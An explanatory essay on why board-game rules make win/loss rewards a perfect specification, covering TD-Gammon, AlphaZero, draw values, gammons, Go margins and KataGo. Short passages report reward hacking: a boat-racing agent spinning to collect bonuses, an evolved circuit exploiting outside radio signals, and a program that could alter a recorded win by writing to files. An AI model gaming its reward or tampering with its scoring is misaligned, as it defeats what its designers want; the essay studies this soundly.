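# Why board-game rules make outcome rewards a perfect specification

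## What an outcome reward is and what would make it perfect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that measures how well it did. For most tasks, it is hard for the designer to decide what should earn the reward. A household robot should clean thoroughly, break nothing and keep out of people's way, but there is no agreed way to measure all of that with one number. Board games are an exception. Programs have matched or surpassed the best human players at backgammon, chess and Go by learning from the results of games they played against themselves.

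Because rewarding only the result has worked in board games, people are tempted to train programs for other work the same way. Whether they can depends on what made it work in games, and much of that is easy to miss because players had settled the rules over centuries, before anyone wrote programs to play.

### One game of backgammon

In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a board in opposite directions, moving as the dice allow. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins.

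Suppose a program plays White. The standard vocabulary comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning. The program is the agent, the part that learns and decides. The board, the dice and Black make up its environment. At each turn the agent receives a state (the position and the roll), picks an action (a legal move), and then receives a new state and a reward. One complete game is an episode, and how it ends does not affect how the next one starts. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, formally a probability for each available action in each state. "Always hit a lone checker if you can" is a crude policy, and a trained neural network defines another.

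The agent's aim is to make its total reward over an episode as large as possible on average. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and T is the last step, the total is

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T.

Many tasks give rewards along the way. Sutton and Barto mention a robot that earns +1 for each empty can it collects, and another that loses a point for every moment it spends in a maze. For chess they propose +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The chess reward is an outcome reward, which means it comes only at the end of an attempt and depends on the result, not on how the player reached it. A win by a sacrifice and a slow hundred-move win both earn +1. All the terms of the sum except the last are zero, so G is the score of the final result, usually written z. The average score of a chess policy is then its chance of winning minus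 its chance of losing.

*Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) describes a board game's rules as fixing the starting position, the moves permitted in each position, the positions in which play ends, and the outcome for each of those final positions. Such rules are closed, meaning that they cover everything that can happen in the game. Epstein has in mind games without chance, but dice change little. With dice, a move can lead to several possible next positions, each with a known probability, instead of just one as in chess.

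### Two programs that learned from results

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. It used a small neural network to estimate who would win from a given backgammon position. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* described the first experiments in 1991. In the simplest form, the final reward z was 1 if White won and 0 if Black won, so the network's output estimated White's probability of winning. The network chose the moves for both sides by scoring the positions the player could reach and taking the highest on White's turn and the lowest on Black's.

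The learning happened by comparing each estimate with the next one. Write Y_t for the network's estimate at step t and w for its adjustable weights. After each move the program changed the weights by

α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k, summed over k = 1 to t.

The term in brackets is how much the estimate changed after one more move. The gradient ∇Y_k gives the direction to shift the weights to raise the estimate for the position at step k. The number α sets the size of the correction, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game it reaches. At λ = 0 the program corrects only the latest estimate, while at λ = 1 the correction reaches the opening move at full strength. At the end of the game there is no next estimate, so z takes its place. This is the only step that uses the actual result of the game. Every earlier step adjusts the network's estimates to match its own later ones,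 and without z the estimates could agree perfectly with each other and still have nothing to do with who wins.

There was reason to doubt that this would work. The weights started out random, so both sides played at random, and games that take decent players 50 to 60 moves could run to several thousand. Tesauro measured progress against Gammontool, a commercial program that a good intermediate player beats about 60% of the time. The random networks won about 1% of their games against it. After about 200,000 games against itself, the best network won 66.2%. A comparable network trained on more than 15,000 positions with the moves experts preferred won 59.4%.

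These first networks received as input only the number of checkers at each position on the board. Tesauro then added features he had designed by hand for an earlier program, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). All the versions that played world-class humans had these features, so TD-Gammon did not reach that level without built-in knowledge of backgammon. But the features changed only the network's input, not the reward, so a network that built strong blockades and lost still received the reward for a loss.

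Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three strong players, including the former world champion Bill Robertie. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 exhibition games. Version 2.1, after about 1.5 million training games, lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Robertie pulled ahead only in the last game.

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same idea on a far larger scale to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and almost nothing else. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to +1, and a list p of probabilities, one for each move.

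Training goes round a loop. From the current position the program runs a search, playing out 800 short lines of imagined moves and spending most of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The share of the search that each move received becomes a second list of probabilities, π. (The letter often stands for a policy, and here it is one: the policy that the search recommends.) The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then score the final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. That score is z, and the program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

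l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gave a position v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64; with v = 0.9, it would be 0.01. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. If the search divided its effort 70 to 30 between two moves, the penalty is 0.69 for a network that rated them equal and 0.61, the lowest possible, for one that matched the 70 to 30 split. The third term is small and penalises large weights, which tend to go with over-fitting; the constant c sets how much this term counts.

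Only the first term contains the result of the game. The second trains the network to match the search's move choices, which can be bad, so in a sense it trains the network on something other than winning. But the search bases those choices on the values v, which the first term ties to real results, and on any finished games it reaches, which it scores by the rules. The loop doesn't use any person's opinion about good chess.

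For chess, the training loop ran through 44 million games and updated the network 700,000 times, each time on a batch of 4,096 positions. Silver and colleagues then had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program built on handwritten evaluation rules. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

### Why captures should earn nothing

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might find a way to do those things and still lose. They write that the reward is for conveying "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They would therefore leave out of the reward the piece values that beginners learn, about nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop or knight, even though these might help a program that starts out moving at random.

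An old opening trap shows the danger of rewarding captures. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6, White plays 5. Nxe5, moving the knight that shielded the white queen. Black can now take the knight, worth three points, or the queen, worth nine. A player rewarded for captures takes the queen. White then checks with the bishop on f7, and the black king moves to the only square it can. White's other knight gives checkmate on move seven, so Black loses despite having captured a queen for two pawns.

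Making the bonus tiny next to the reward for winning helps avoid the trap, but it does not make the reward right. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 for each pawn's worth of captured material. A player that wins 60% of its games, loses 40% and captures 15 points' worth in an average game scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A worse player that wins 58%, loses 42% and captures 25 points' worth scores higher, at 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. With a smaller bonus, two players must be closer in skill for the worse one to score higher, but any bonus above zero could still put some pair in the wrong order.

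A proxy is a measure, such as captured material, that is rewarded in place of the result the designer wants, and it is often a good guide. The example shows that a reward has to rank policies correctly, because training moves from one policy to another whenever the second scores higher.

### A definition of perfect

That gives the definition. Take all the policies that the agent can actually carry out. For each policy A, let J(A) be its expected reward, and let D(A) be how good the designer would judge it to be, with full knowledge of what it does. The reward is a perfect specification if, for every pair of policies A and B in the set,

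J(A) > J(B) exactly when D(A) > D(B).

So the reward must put every policy in the designer's order, ties included. The numbers themselves need not match: doubling every reward changes nothing.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards "equivalent" if they order the policies identically. They call two rewards "hackable" if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" if no such pair exists. Unhackability is weaker than equivalence because it allows one reward to rank two policies equally when the other ranks one above the other. A reward that is the same whatever happens is therefore unhackable with respect to any goal, but it is useless for training, so a perfect specification must meet a stronger condition than unhackability.

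Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two, it will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner prefers the reverse. If it earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it will never rank a worse set of rooms above a better one. This second reward is unhackable, but it isn't perfect, because the robot gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen too.

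The two-room reward is safe for a robot with fixed habits, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random some of the time. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, every day, while policy B cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days in ten. The two-room reward gives A 1 and B 0.9, while the owner values A at 1 and B at 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent may use any random policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. A proxy that is merely incomplete therefore cannot be safe against every policy.

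Other researchers find this standard too strict for practical use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that only a rescaled copy of the true reward can meet it, and argues that a useful definition should set a threshold of true performance below which the proxy has failed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but also remarks on its strictness. The objection seems right for household robots, because a standard that every available reward fails does not help anyone choose between them. Board-game rewards, however, can meet the standard. The expected reward of a chess policy depends only on how often it wins, draws and loses. If the designer cares about nothing else, choosing the right values for those three outcomes is enough to rank every policy correctly, though the value of a draw takes some thought.

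The condition "who cares about nothing else" matters because the rules of chess make the reward perfect only for winning at chess. Epstein argues that the drive for playing strength has produced programs that cannot explain their moves, and that something people need is lost as a result. AlphaZero's reward would be a poor specification for a designer who wanted a chess teacher, since a win earns the same reward whether the play is clear or incomprehensible.

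### Two ways to fall short

A reward can fail the definition by giving some result the wrong score. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a program learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Whoever chose the score as the reward had wrongly assumed that a high total meant a good race, so the program earned a high reward for racing badly.

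It can also fail because the agent is able to do more than the designer expected. They also cite an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that was meant to generate its own oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The test was sensible for circuits that oscillate, but the designers had not considered that a circuit might pick up a signal from elsewhere. Both cases are loopholes, ways to obtain the reward without doing what the designer meant, but they need different repairs. The boat's score has to be improved, whereas the circuit has to be tested either in a way that detects outside signals or in a room without them.

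The definition covers both failures because it applies to every policy the agent can carry out, and that set depends on the environment as much as on the agent. Sutton and Barto insist that the agent must not be able to change the reward computation at will. TD-Gammon met this condition because it could only choose among legal moves and had no way to load the dice or alter the score. If a chess program could also write to the computer's files, it could carry out more policies, and +1 for a recorded win might no longer be a perfect specification, even though the rules of chess would be the same.

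### Faithful and learnable

A reward is faithful if it agrees with what the designer wants, and a perfect specification is a reward that is faithful everywhere. A program may still be unable to learn from a perfect specification. A reward is learnable if a learner can improve from it using resources that someone can provide.

A reward can be learnable or faithful without being both. Rewarding captures in chess is not faithful, but it is highly learnable, because even a player moving at random captures something every few moves and is rewarded at once. Rewarding only the win is faithful but can be close to unlearnable. Tesauro points out that, unless the rules forbid it, two random players in a game without dice might move their pieces back and forth forever, so the reward would never arrive. Even when it does arrive, it is a single number for a whole game, and the learner has to work out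 which of its moves deserve the credit.

Arthur Samuel faced this trade-off in the 1950s with a program that learned checkers partly by playing itself. According to Tesauro, Samuel found that he had to give the program at least one fixed intermediate goal, material advantage, in addition to winning. This made learning easier but made the program's goals somewhat less faithful to the real aim of the game. TD-Gammon had no such intermediate goal, and its success was early evidence that this compromise is not always necessary.

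The same distinction helps to find the cause when a trained program behaves badly. The spinning boat was a specification failure, because its bad behaviour received a high reward. TD-Gammon's first random networks, which lost 99 games in 100, were a learning failure, because their bad play received a low reward and training had not yet removed it. More training cures many learning failures, but it tends to make a specification failure worse because the program gets better at whatever increases the reward.

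A designer who wants to train on results alone therefore needs a reward that is both faithful and learnable. In board games, unambiguous results and closed rules make the reward faithful. The designer first decides what counts as winning and what each result is worth, then completes the rules until every possible game has a result. Simulation and self-play make the reward learnable. Simulating a game takes little compute, so the learner can play millions of them. In self-play, the learner plays against itself or a recent copy of itself, so its opponent's strength keeps pace with its own. After training, the designer checks the player against what they originally wanted.

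The simulator, the program that works out what follows from each move, has to be fast enough for the learner to play the many games it needs. It also has to be exact, because the learner trains only on the simulator's version of the rules, so a mistake in how it ends or scores a game is a mistake in the reward. Board games allow both speed and exactness, since the rules of chess, for example, fit in a modest program that can fully replace the board. Tesauro warned in 1995 that other applications might not have this advantage. He noted that a program learning to trade on a financial market might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from, whereas a backgammon program can always play another game.

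## Deciding what counts as winning and what each result is worth

A designer who rewards results has to list the possible results and assign a number to each. The rules of a board game provide the complete list, but they do less to determine the numbers than people tend to assume.

### Why a win needs no proxy

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle separated regulative rules from constitutive ones. Regulative rules govern something that would go on without them, as etiquette governs how people deal with each other. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern, and Searle gave them the general form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, an attack on the king that no legal move can answer counts as checkmate. Without the rules of chess, carved pieces could still stand on a squared board, but no arrangement of them would be checkmate.

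A program that scores a chess game applies a rule rather than measuring something. Meeting the rule for checkmate is all it takes to win, so there is nothing more about winning that the score could miss. A thermometer, by contrast, can be wrong because the temperature exists whether or not anyone reads it. A bug can still make the scoring program misapply the rule, but anyone can find the mistake by checking the position against the rule.

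A patient's health, unlike a win in a board game, exists independently of any rule. A hospital can count patients as "recovered" if they go home and do not return within thirty days, but that rule only determines what the hospital records. A patient recorded as recovered may have been too ill to travel back. A program rewarded for recorded recoveries is therefore pursuing a proxy for health, however carefully the hospital words the rule.

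In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits describes playing a game as trying to bring about some state of affairs while accepting rules that forbid the most efficient ways of doing it. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but carrying it there by hand would not win the game. A win therefore depends on how the player reached the final position, because every move must be legal. A scoring program that checked only the final board would accept a checkmate delivered by a rook that had moved diagonally. Chess programs prevent this by allowing only legal moves.

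C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) explains why players can treat such a simple goal as the whole point while they play. Games offer what he calls value clarity, meaning that players know exactly what they are pursuing and how well they have done. Outside games, people have many values that are hard to compare, and Nguyen warns that they can lose sight of those values if they adopt a simple score instead.

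### How many of the numbers matter

Suppose a game can only be won or lost, a win earns a and a loss earns b. A policy that wins with probability p has the expected reward

J = pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b).

As long as a is greater than b, J rises whenever p rises. Rewards of 1 and 0, +1 and −1, or 100 and −3 therefore rank all policies in the same order, by their chance of winning. When a game has only two results, the designer just has to make the reward for winning larger than the reward for losing.

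When a game has three possible results, the designer has a real choice about what each is worth. Every game ends in exactly one result, so adding a constant to all the rewards adds it to every policy's average reward, and multiplying them all by a positive number multiplies every average by that number. Neither operation, nor a combination of the two (a positive affine transformation), changes the order of the policies. The designer can therefore always shift and scale the rewards so that the worst result is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. With n results, that leaves n − 2 numbers to choose, and these do affect the order.

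Once the values of a win and a loss are fixed, the only number left to choose in chess is the value of a draw, d. This choice can change which of two policies scores higher. For example, policy A wins half its games and loses the other half, while policy B wins 10%, draws 85% and loses 5%. The usual scale of −1, 0 and +1 puts a draw halfway between a loss and a win, so B scores slightly higher on average. Football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw, which puts a draw only a third of the way up, so A would score higher. In an Armageddon game, used to break ties in chess tournaments, a draw counts as a win for Black, so B would score higher when playing Black.

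| Scoring | d | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, +1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3-1-0 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Armageddon as White (1 for a win, otherwise 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Armageddon as Black (0 for a loss, otherwise 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

With a loss worth 0, a draw worth d and a win worth 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1 + 0.85d, so they tie when d is about 0.47. The usual chess scale sets d at 0.5, which puts B slightly ahead. In general, any error in d, however small, can change the ranking of some pair of players. If one designer sets d at 0.5 and another at 0.45, they will disagree about whether a player who always draws is better than one who wins 48% of the time and loses the rest.

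The rules of chess define a draw but do not fix its value, d, which depends on what the game is for. One way to find d is to ask the designer for the lowest chance of winning, with a loss otherwise, that they would accept in place of a certain draw. Someone who would swap the draw for a 40% chance of a win, but not for 39%, values it at 0.4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used such gambles to put numbers on preferences in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The method assumes that the designer judges a policy by the average value of its results, so no choice of d would suit a designer who rejects any policy that loses more than 5% of its games, however often it wins.

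The value of a draw, d, often follows from the tournament the game belongs to. A player who needs a win in the last round to take the title should value a draw at 0, and a player who needs only a draw should value it at 1. Both want the title, which they either win or don't, so d no longer has to be chosen separately. It is the chance of taking the title after a draw, rescaled so that the chance after a loss is 0 and the chance after a win is 1.

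The choice of d can also determine whether chess is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Chess is zero-sum on the usual scale and under Armageddon scoring, where White's loss from a draw is Black's gain. Under 3-1-0 scoring, a decisive game gives out three points in total and a draw only two, so the players have a shared interest in avoiding draws. Two players who took turns winning would average 1.5 points a game, against 1 if they always drew. AlphaZero's search computes a position's value for one side as minus its value for the other, so its designers could not have switched to 3-1-0 scoring just by changing the reward.

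### How chess programs value a draw

AlphaZero counted a draw as half a win. So did the early versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero method, according to the project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). If a network gives a position the value 0 on the −1 to +1 scale, the game may therefore be a dead draw or a sharp game that either side could win.

Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In the developers' example, these are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%. On the usual scale, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the position is worth 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114 to the player. If the player were White in an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a loss for White, the same position would be worth 0.395 − 0.324 − 0.281 = −0.21. The developers can therefore change the value of a draw without training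 a new network. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a setting for this value, which is 0 by default for standard scoring and can be set to −1 for Armageddon.

But changing the value of a draw after training is not quite the same as training with the new value. The network learned its forecasts from games in which a draw was worth half a win, and players who need to win take different risks. When the developers introduced the setting in March 2020, they also tried training entirely on Armageddon games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the setting had little effect on which openings Leela chose, and that its Armageddon play suffered because White's chances of winning between strong programs were too slim. The reward matched the rules of Armageddon, but it was hard to learn from because almost every game had the same result.

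In 2012, Stockfish's developers added a "contempt factor" to the program, which AlphaZero later beat (Next Chess Move, 2012). It let the program score a draw below zero when a game ended by repetition or by the rule that limits play without captures or pawn moves. The developers meant it for games against weaker opponents, where a draw is disappointing.

A contempt factor, which lowers the score a chess program gives to a draw, mostly corrects a bad forecast. Suppose a program can repeat moves in a level position and take a draw at once. Its search assumes an opponent as good as itself, so it scores playing on at 0, the same as the draw. But under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.91 per game, counting draws as half. Against such an opponent, playing on is much better than taking the draw, even if a draw is still worth exactly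 half a win. A program that accurately forecast its results against that opponent would avoid the draw without a contempt factor.

Since version 0.30, Leela has let users enter the difference in rating between the players, and it adjusts its forecast probabilities of winning, drawing and losing to match. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of asking Leela for openings to play as White against someone rated 400 points lower, which leads it to look for sharper play. The adjustment does not affect the part of the network that proposes moves, so the Leela Chess Zero project recommends searching at least 10,000 positions for it to take effect.

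Stockfish's developers removed their contempt setting in June 2021. They had tried hard to make it work after the program moved to neural-network evaluation, but "nothing really worked", according to the note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021). Removing the setting was equivalent to fixing contempt at zero, so both programs came to treat a draw as worth half a win by default, as most chess tournaments do.

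### Double wins in backgammon

Backgammon has no draws, but a player can win by different amounts. If the loser has not taken any checkers off the board, the win is a "gammon" and counts double. A rarer win, called a "backgammon", counts triple.

TD-Gammon's full version had four outputs, one for each combination of winner (White or Black) and size of win (plain or gammon). Tesauro left out triple wins because they were rare. This made the reward slightly imperfect, since it could misrank two policies that differed only in how often they won triple, but the error must have been small. He also trained the network without the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes during a game. To handle doubling, he fed the trained network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

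When players bet on each game, the four results are worth −2, −1, +1 and +2 times the stake. In a match, where the first player to reach a set number of points wins, those values can be badly wrong. Suppose two equally good players are in a match to five points and the doubling cube is out of play.

- At 4–4, whoever wins the game wins the match. A gammon is worth no more than a plain win.
- A player trailing 3–4 who wins a plain game levels the match, for a 50% chance of winning it. A gammon wins it outright, so it is worth twice as much as a plain win.

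Suppose a careful backgammon policy wins 60% of its games, all for one point, while a bold one wins 35% for one point and 20% by a gammon, worth two. Neither ever loses a gammon. In money play, the careful policy averages 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points per game and the bold one averages 0.35 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.30. At 4–4 in a match to five, the careful policy is better because any win takes the match, giving it a 60% chance against 55%. At 3–4 down, the bold policy is better. A gammon wins the match and a one-point win leads to 4–4, so if the chances there are even, the bold policy wins the match 20% + 17.5% = 37.5% of the time, against 30% for the careful one. No fixed reward for gammons is therefore right at every score. Rewarding the match result is right at every score because a match can only be won or lost, but the learner then needs the score as an input and receives its reward only after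 several games.

### Why a program gives away points at Go

In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for Black moving first. A program rewarded only for winning gets the same reward for a half-point win as for a fifty-point win.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point in May 2017. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said afterwards that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and not the margin, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). If one move wins 99% of the time, usually by 2.5 points, and another wins 97% of the time, usually by 20.5, a reward for winning alone favours the first. A player who chooses that move usually wins by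 18 fewer points but is two percentage points more likely to win.

Caution explains only some of the lost points. When a program is far ahead, nearly every sensible move wins almost always. The differences between these moves may be smaller than the errors in the network's estimates, so the choice is close to arbitrary. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, call these slack moves and note that they occasionally lose enough of the lead to change the result. When that happens, it is a learning failure, because the program has failed by its own reward. A half-point win satisfies a designer who wants wins, but it is a specification failure if the designer wanted a demonstration of good endgame play.

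Morandin, Amato and colleagues point out in *SAI* that such programs also play badly in handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. The stronger side begins so far behind that its estimated chance of winning gives it little guidance.

Morandin and colleagues explain that the obvious repair, rewarding the margin itself, makes a program weaker because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by 0.5 points 95% of the time and loses by 1.5 points otherwise, for an average margin of 0.475 − 0.075 = 0.4. Another wins by 60.5 points 10% of the time and loses by 3.5 points otherwise, for an average of 6.05 − 3.15 = 2.9. A program rewarded for its margin would choose the second move and lose nine games out of ten.

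### KataGo's compromise

David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play but gives some weight to the score. He wanted it to be more useful for analysing people's games and for handicap play. If x is the final margin, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the second rewards points. Here b is the width of the board, which is 19 at full size, and c sets how much points count. Wu began with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. The arctangent curve flattens far from its centre, which limits the effect of very large margins. With c = 0.4 and x₀ = 0, winning by 19 points adds 0.20, and winning by 57 adds only 0.32.

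At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network currently expects, so the curve is steepest around that margin. Without this adjustment, a program 60 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve, where a few points would again make little difference to its choice of moves.

With c = 0.4, every win scores above 0.6 and every loss below −0.6, so the score term can never make a loss worth more than a win. But it can still lead the program to choose a move with a lower chance of winning. Suppose KataGo's predicted result is a 20-point win. One move wins 99% of the time but is expected to reduce the margin to 10, while another wins 97% of the time and is expected to raise it to 25. If we treat those margins as certain, the first move scores 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86 and the second scores 0.94 + 0.07 = 1.01, so KataGo would play the second. Its combined reward is therefore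 not a perfect specification of winning. An analyst may prefer this reward, but the rules of Go don't set c at 0.4.

One version of the program's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, gives winning and losing a weight of 1.0 and splits the score term into a "static" part weighted 0.10 and a "dynamic" part weighted 0.30. It counts a draw as half a win. Users can change all four numbers.

Wu's second use of the score doesn't change the reward. He trained the network to predict the final margin and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone can't do. In shorter test runs of about two days, Wu found that training without these extra predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Predicting the margin and ownership makes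 the reward easier to learn from without making either part of the goal, so it avoids the compromise Samuel made when he rewarded material in checkers.

Morandin and colleagues' program SAI deals with the margin by changing the question it puts to its network. The network estimates the chance of winning for any komi, using an S-shaped curve,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the player's expected lead after the real komi, x is a number of imaginary bonus points, and β is larger when the score is more settled. If β = 0.5 and a player leads by 10 points, a careless move that gives up 4 of them lowers the chance of winning only from 99.3% to 95.3%. With an imaginary penalty of 10 points, the same move lowers it from 50% to 12%, which is much easier to notice. SAI averages over a range of such penalties when it is ahead. It still maximises a chance of winning, but partly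 in games with a harder target than the real one. Morandin and colleagues tested the idea on a 7×7 board.

### Rewarding the order of results

The same problem arises with speed in chess, where a win in 200 moves earns the same reward as a win in 20. Leela's settings allow a bonus of at most 0.03 for shorter wins, and only once the position's value is above 0.8 or below -0.8. Somebody had to choose these numbers, as with KataGo's c.

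Schmidt and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the choice. In their method, the designer only has to rank the results, for instance from best to worst as fast wins, slow wins, draws, slow losses and fast losses. After each game, a player's reward is the fraction of recent training games whose result was worse for that side, so a result better than 80% of them earns 0.8. As the players improve, a win that used to be exceptional becomes ordinary and earns less.

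The network predicts the result rather than the reward, because the reward for a given result keeps changing. It predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many moves remain if the game is won or lost. The program then converts these predictions into a value using the latest table of results.

Schmidt and colleagues tried this on a small game with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite end. They trained programs with several rewards and tested each program against a perfect player after every 25 training games. Programs rewarded only for the result took a long time to learn to finish won games, and instead kept a winning position until the game timed out as a draw. Even at the end of training, they lost sooner than necessary in losing positions. A reward hand-tuned to favour speed quickly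 produced perfect play, but the researchers used the same reward to score the tests. The ranking reward also led to perfect play, but it started more slowly because there were no past games to compare with at first.

The method still needs numbers for each result, but it sets them from the frequency of past results, which can rank policies badly. Suppose half of a player's recent games were equally bad losses, 40% were slow wins and 10% were fast wins. Each result earns the share of these games that it beats, so a loss earns 0, a slow win 0.5 and a fast win 0.9. A policy that wins fast 60% of the time and loses the rest averages 0.54, so it ranks above a policy that always wins slowly. Few designers who wanted wins first and speed second would agree with that ranking. Schmidt and colleagues offer a partial remedy, an adjustable bonus that widens the gap between losses and wins, but the designer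 must then choose the size of the bonus.

The difficulty doesn't arise in the two-king game because it has no dice and is small enough to play perfectly. A perfect player knows which result each move leads to against best play, so it only needs to know which result is better. The exact value of each result matters when a player must weigh one chance against another, as every real program does in chess, Go and backgammon.

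A designer who wants a program to win by a lot or win quickly can reward larger margins or shorter games, since the margin and the number of moves are part of the game's record. The difficulty is deciding how much chance of winning to give up in exchange. Instructive play is harder to reward because the rules define checkmate but not what makes a game instructive. A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss perfectly specifies the aim of winning, but not these other aims.

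## Writing rules that leave nothing out

A reward of +1 for a win is only as well defined as the rules that decide who has won. Two friends can play with incomplete rules because they can settle an odd case when it comes up. When a program plays millions of games against itself, no one is there to settle such cases, so its designer must settle them all in advance.

### A complete game in five lines

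A program needs closed rules, which fix the starting position, the legal moves, when play ends and the results. It also needs a specification of how each move changes the position, which people rarely think of as a rule.

In one game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Michael Genesereth designed Game Description Language (GDL) at Stanford University for programs meant to play any game from its description. GDL has a keyword for each part of a game's rules.

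| Part of the rules | Counter game | GDL keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Four counters, first player to move | init |
| Legal moves | Remove one counter, or two if at least two are left | legal |
| Effect of a move | The pile shrinks by that number and the turn changes | next |
| End of play | No counters are left | terminal |
| Result | 100 for the player who took the last counter, 0 for the other | goal |

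If whose turn it is counts as part of the position, this game has eight positions, and anyone can check them by hand. All six with counters left have a legal move, and both without counters have a winner. The pile shrinks every turn, so the game ends within four moves. The original GDL cannot describe dice or hidden cards, so backgammon needs a later extension that adds a player who moves at random.

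Small changes would leave gaps in these rules. If players had to remove two or three counters, a player who took three would leave one counter that nobody could legally take, and the game would have no result. If players could pass, they might pass forever. If play ended with one counter left, nobody would have taken the last counter, so nobody would win.

A position has to include everything the rules depend on, including anything not visible on the board. A photograph of a chess game does not show whether the king has moved, which affects whether it may castle. Silver and colleagues therefore gave AlphaZero's chess network the castling rights, how often the position had occurred and how many moves had passed without progress, as well as the placement of the pieces.

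### Scoring one Go position twice

In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and then removes the group from the board. Players stop when neither sees anything left to gain. By then the board often still holds dead stones, which their owner could not save if the opponent tried to capture them.

Under Japanese Go rules, play stops when both players pass, but the game ends only when they have agreed which stones are alive and who owns which territory. *The Japanese Rules* (1989), from Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, requires players to apply the rules "in a spirit of good sense and mutual trust". Stones count as alive if the opponent cannot capture them, or if capturing them would let their owner play a new stone that the opponent could not capture. To apply that definition, a program would have to work out the best play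 for both sides, so it would need to be good at Go before it could score the games it was learning from.

Here is a finished game on a 5×5 board. Neither side has captured anything, and White gets no bonus points.

```
    a b c d e
5   W . B W .
4   . . B W .
3   B B B W W
2   . . B W .
1   . . B W .
```

Black's group and White's main group are both safe, because each surrounds two separate areas that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. The white stone at a5 is dead. Under the Japanese rules, the players agree on this and take it off the board. Black then has eight points of territory. White has four, but the captured stone fills one of them, so Black wins by eight points to three, a margin of five.

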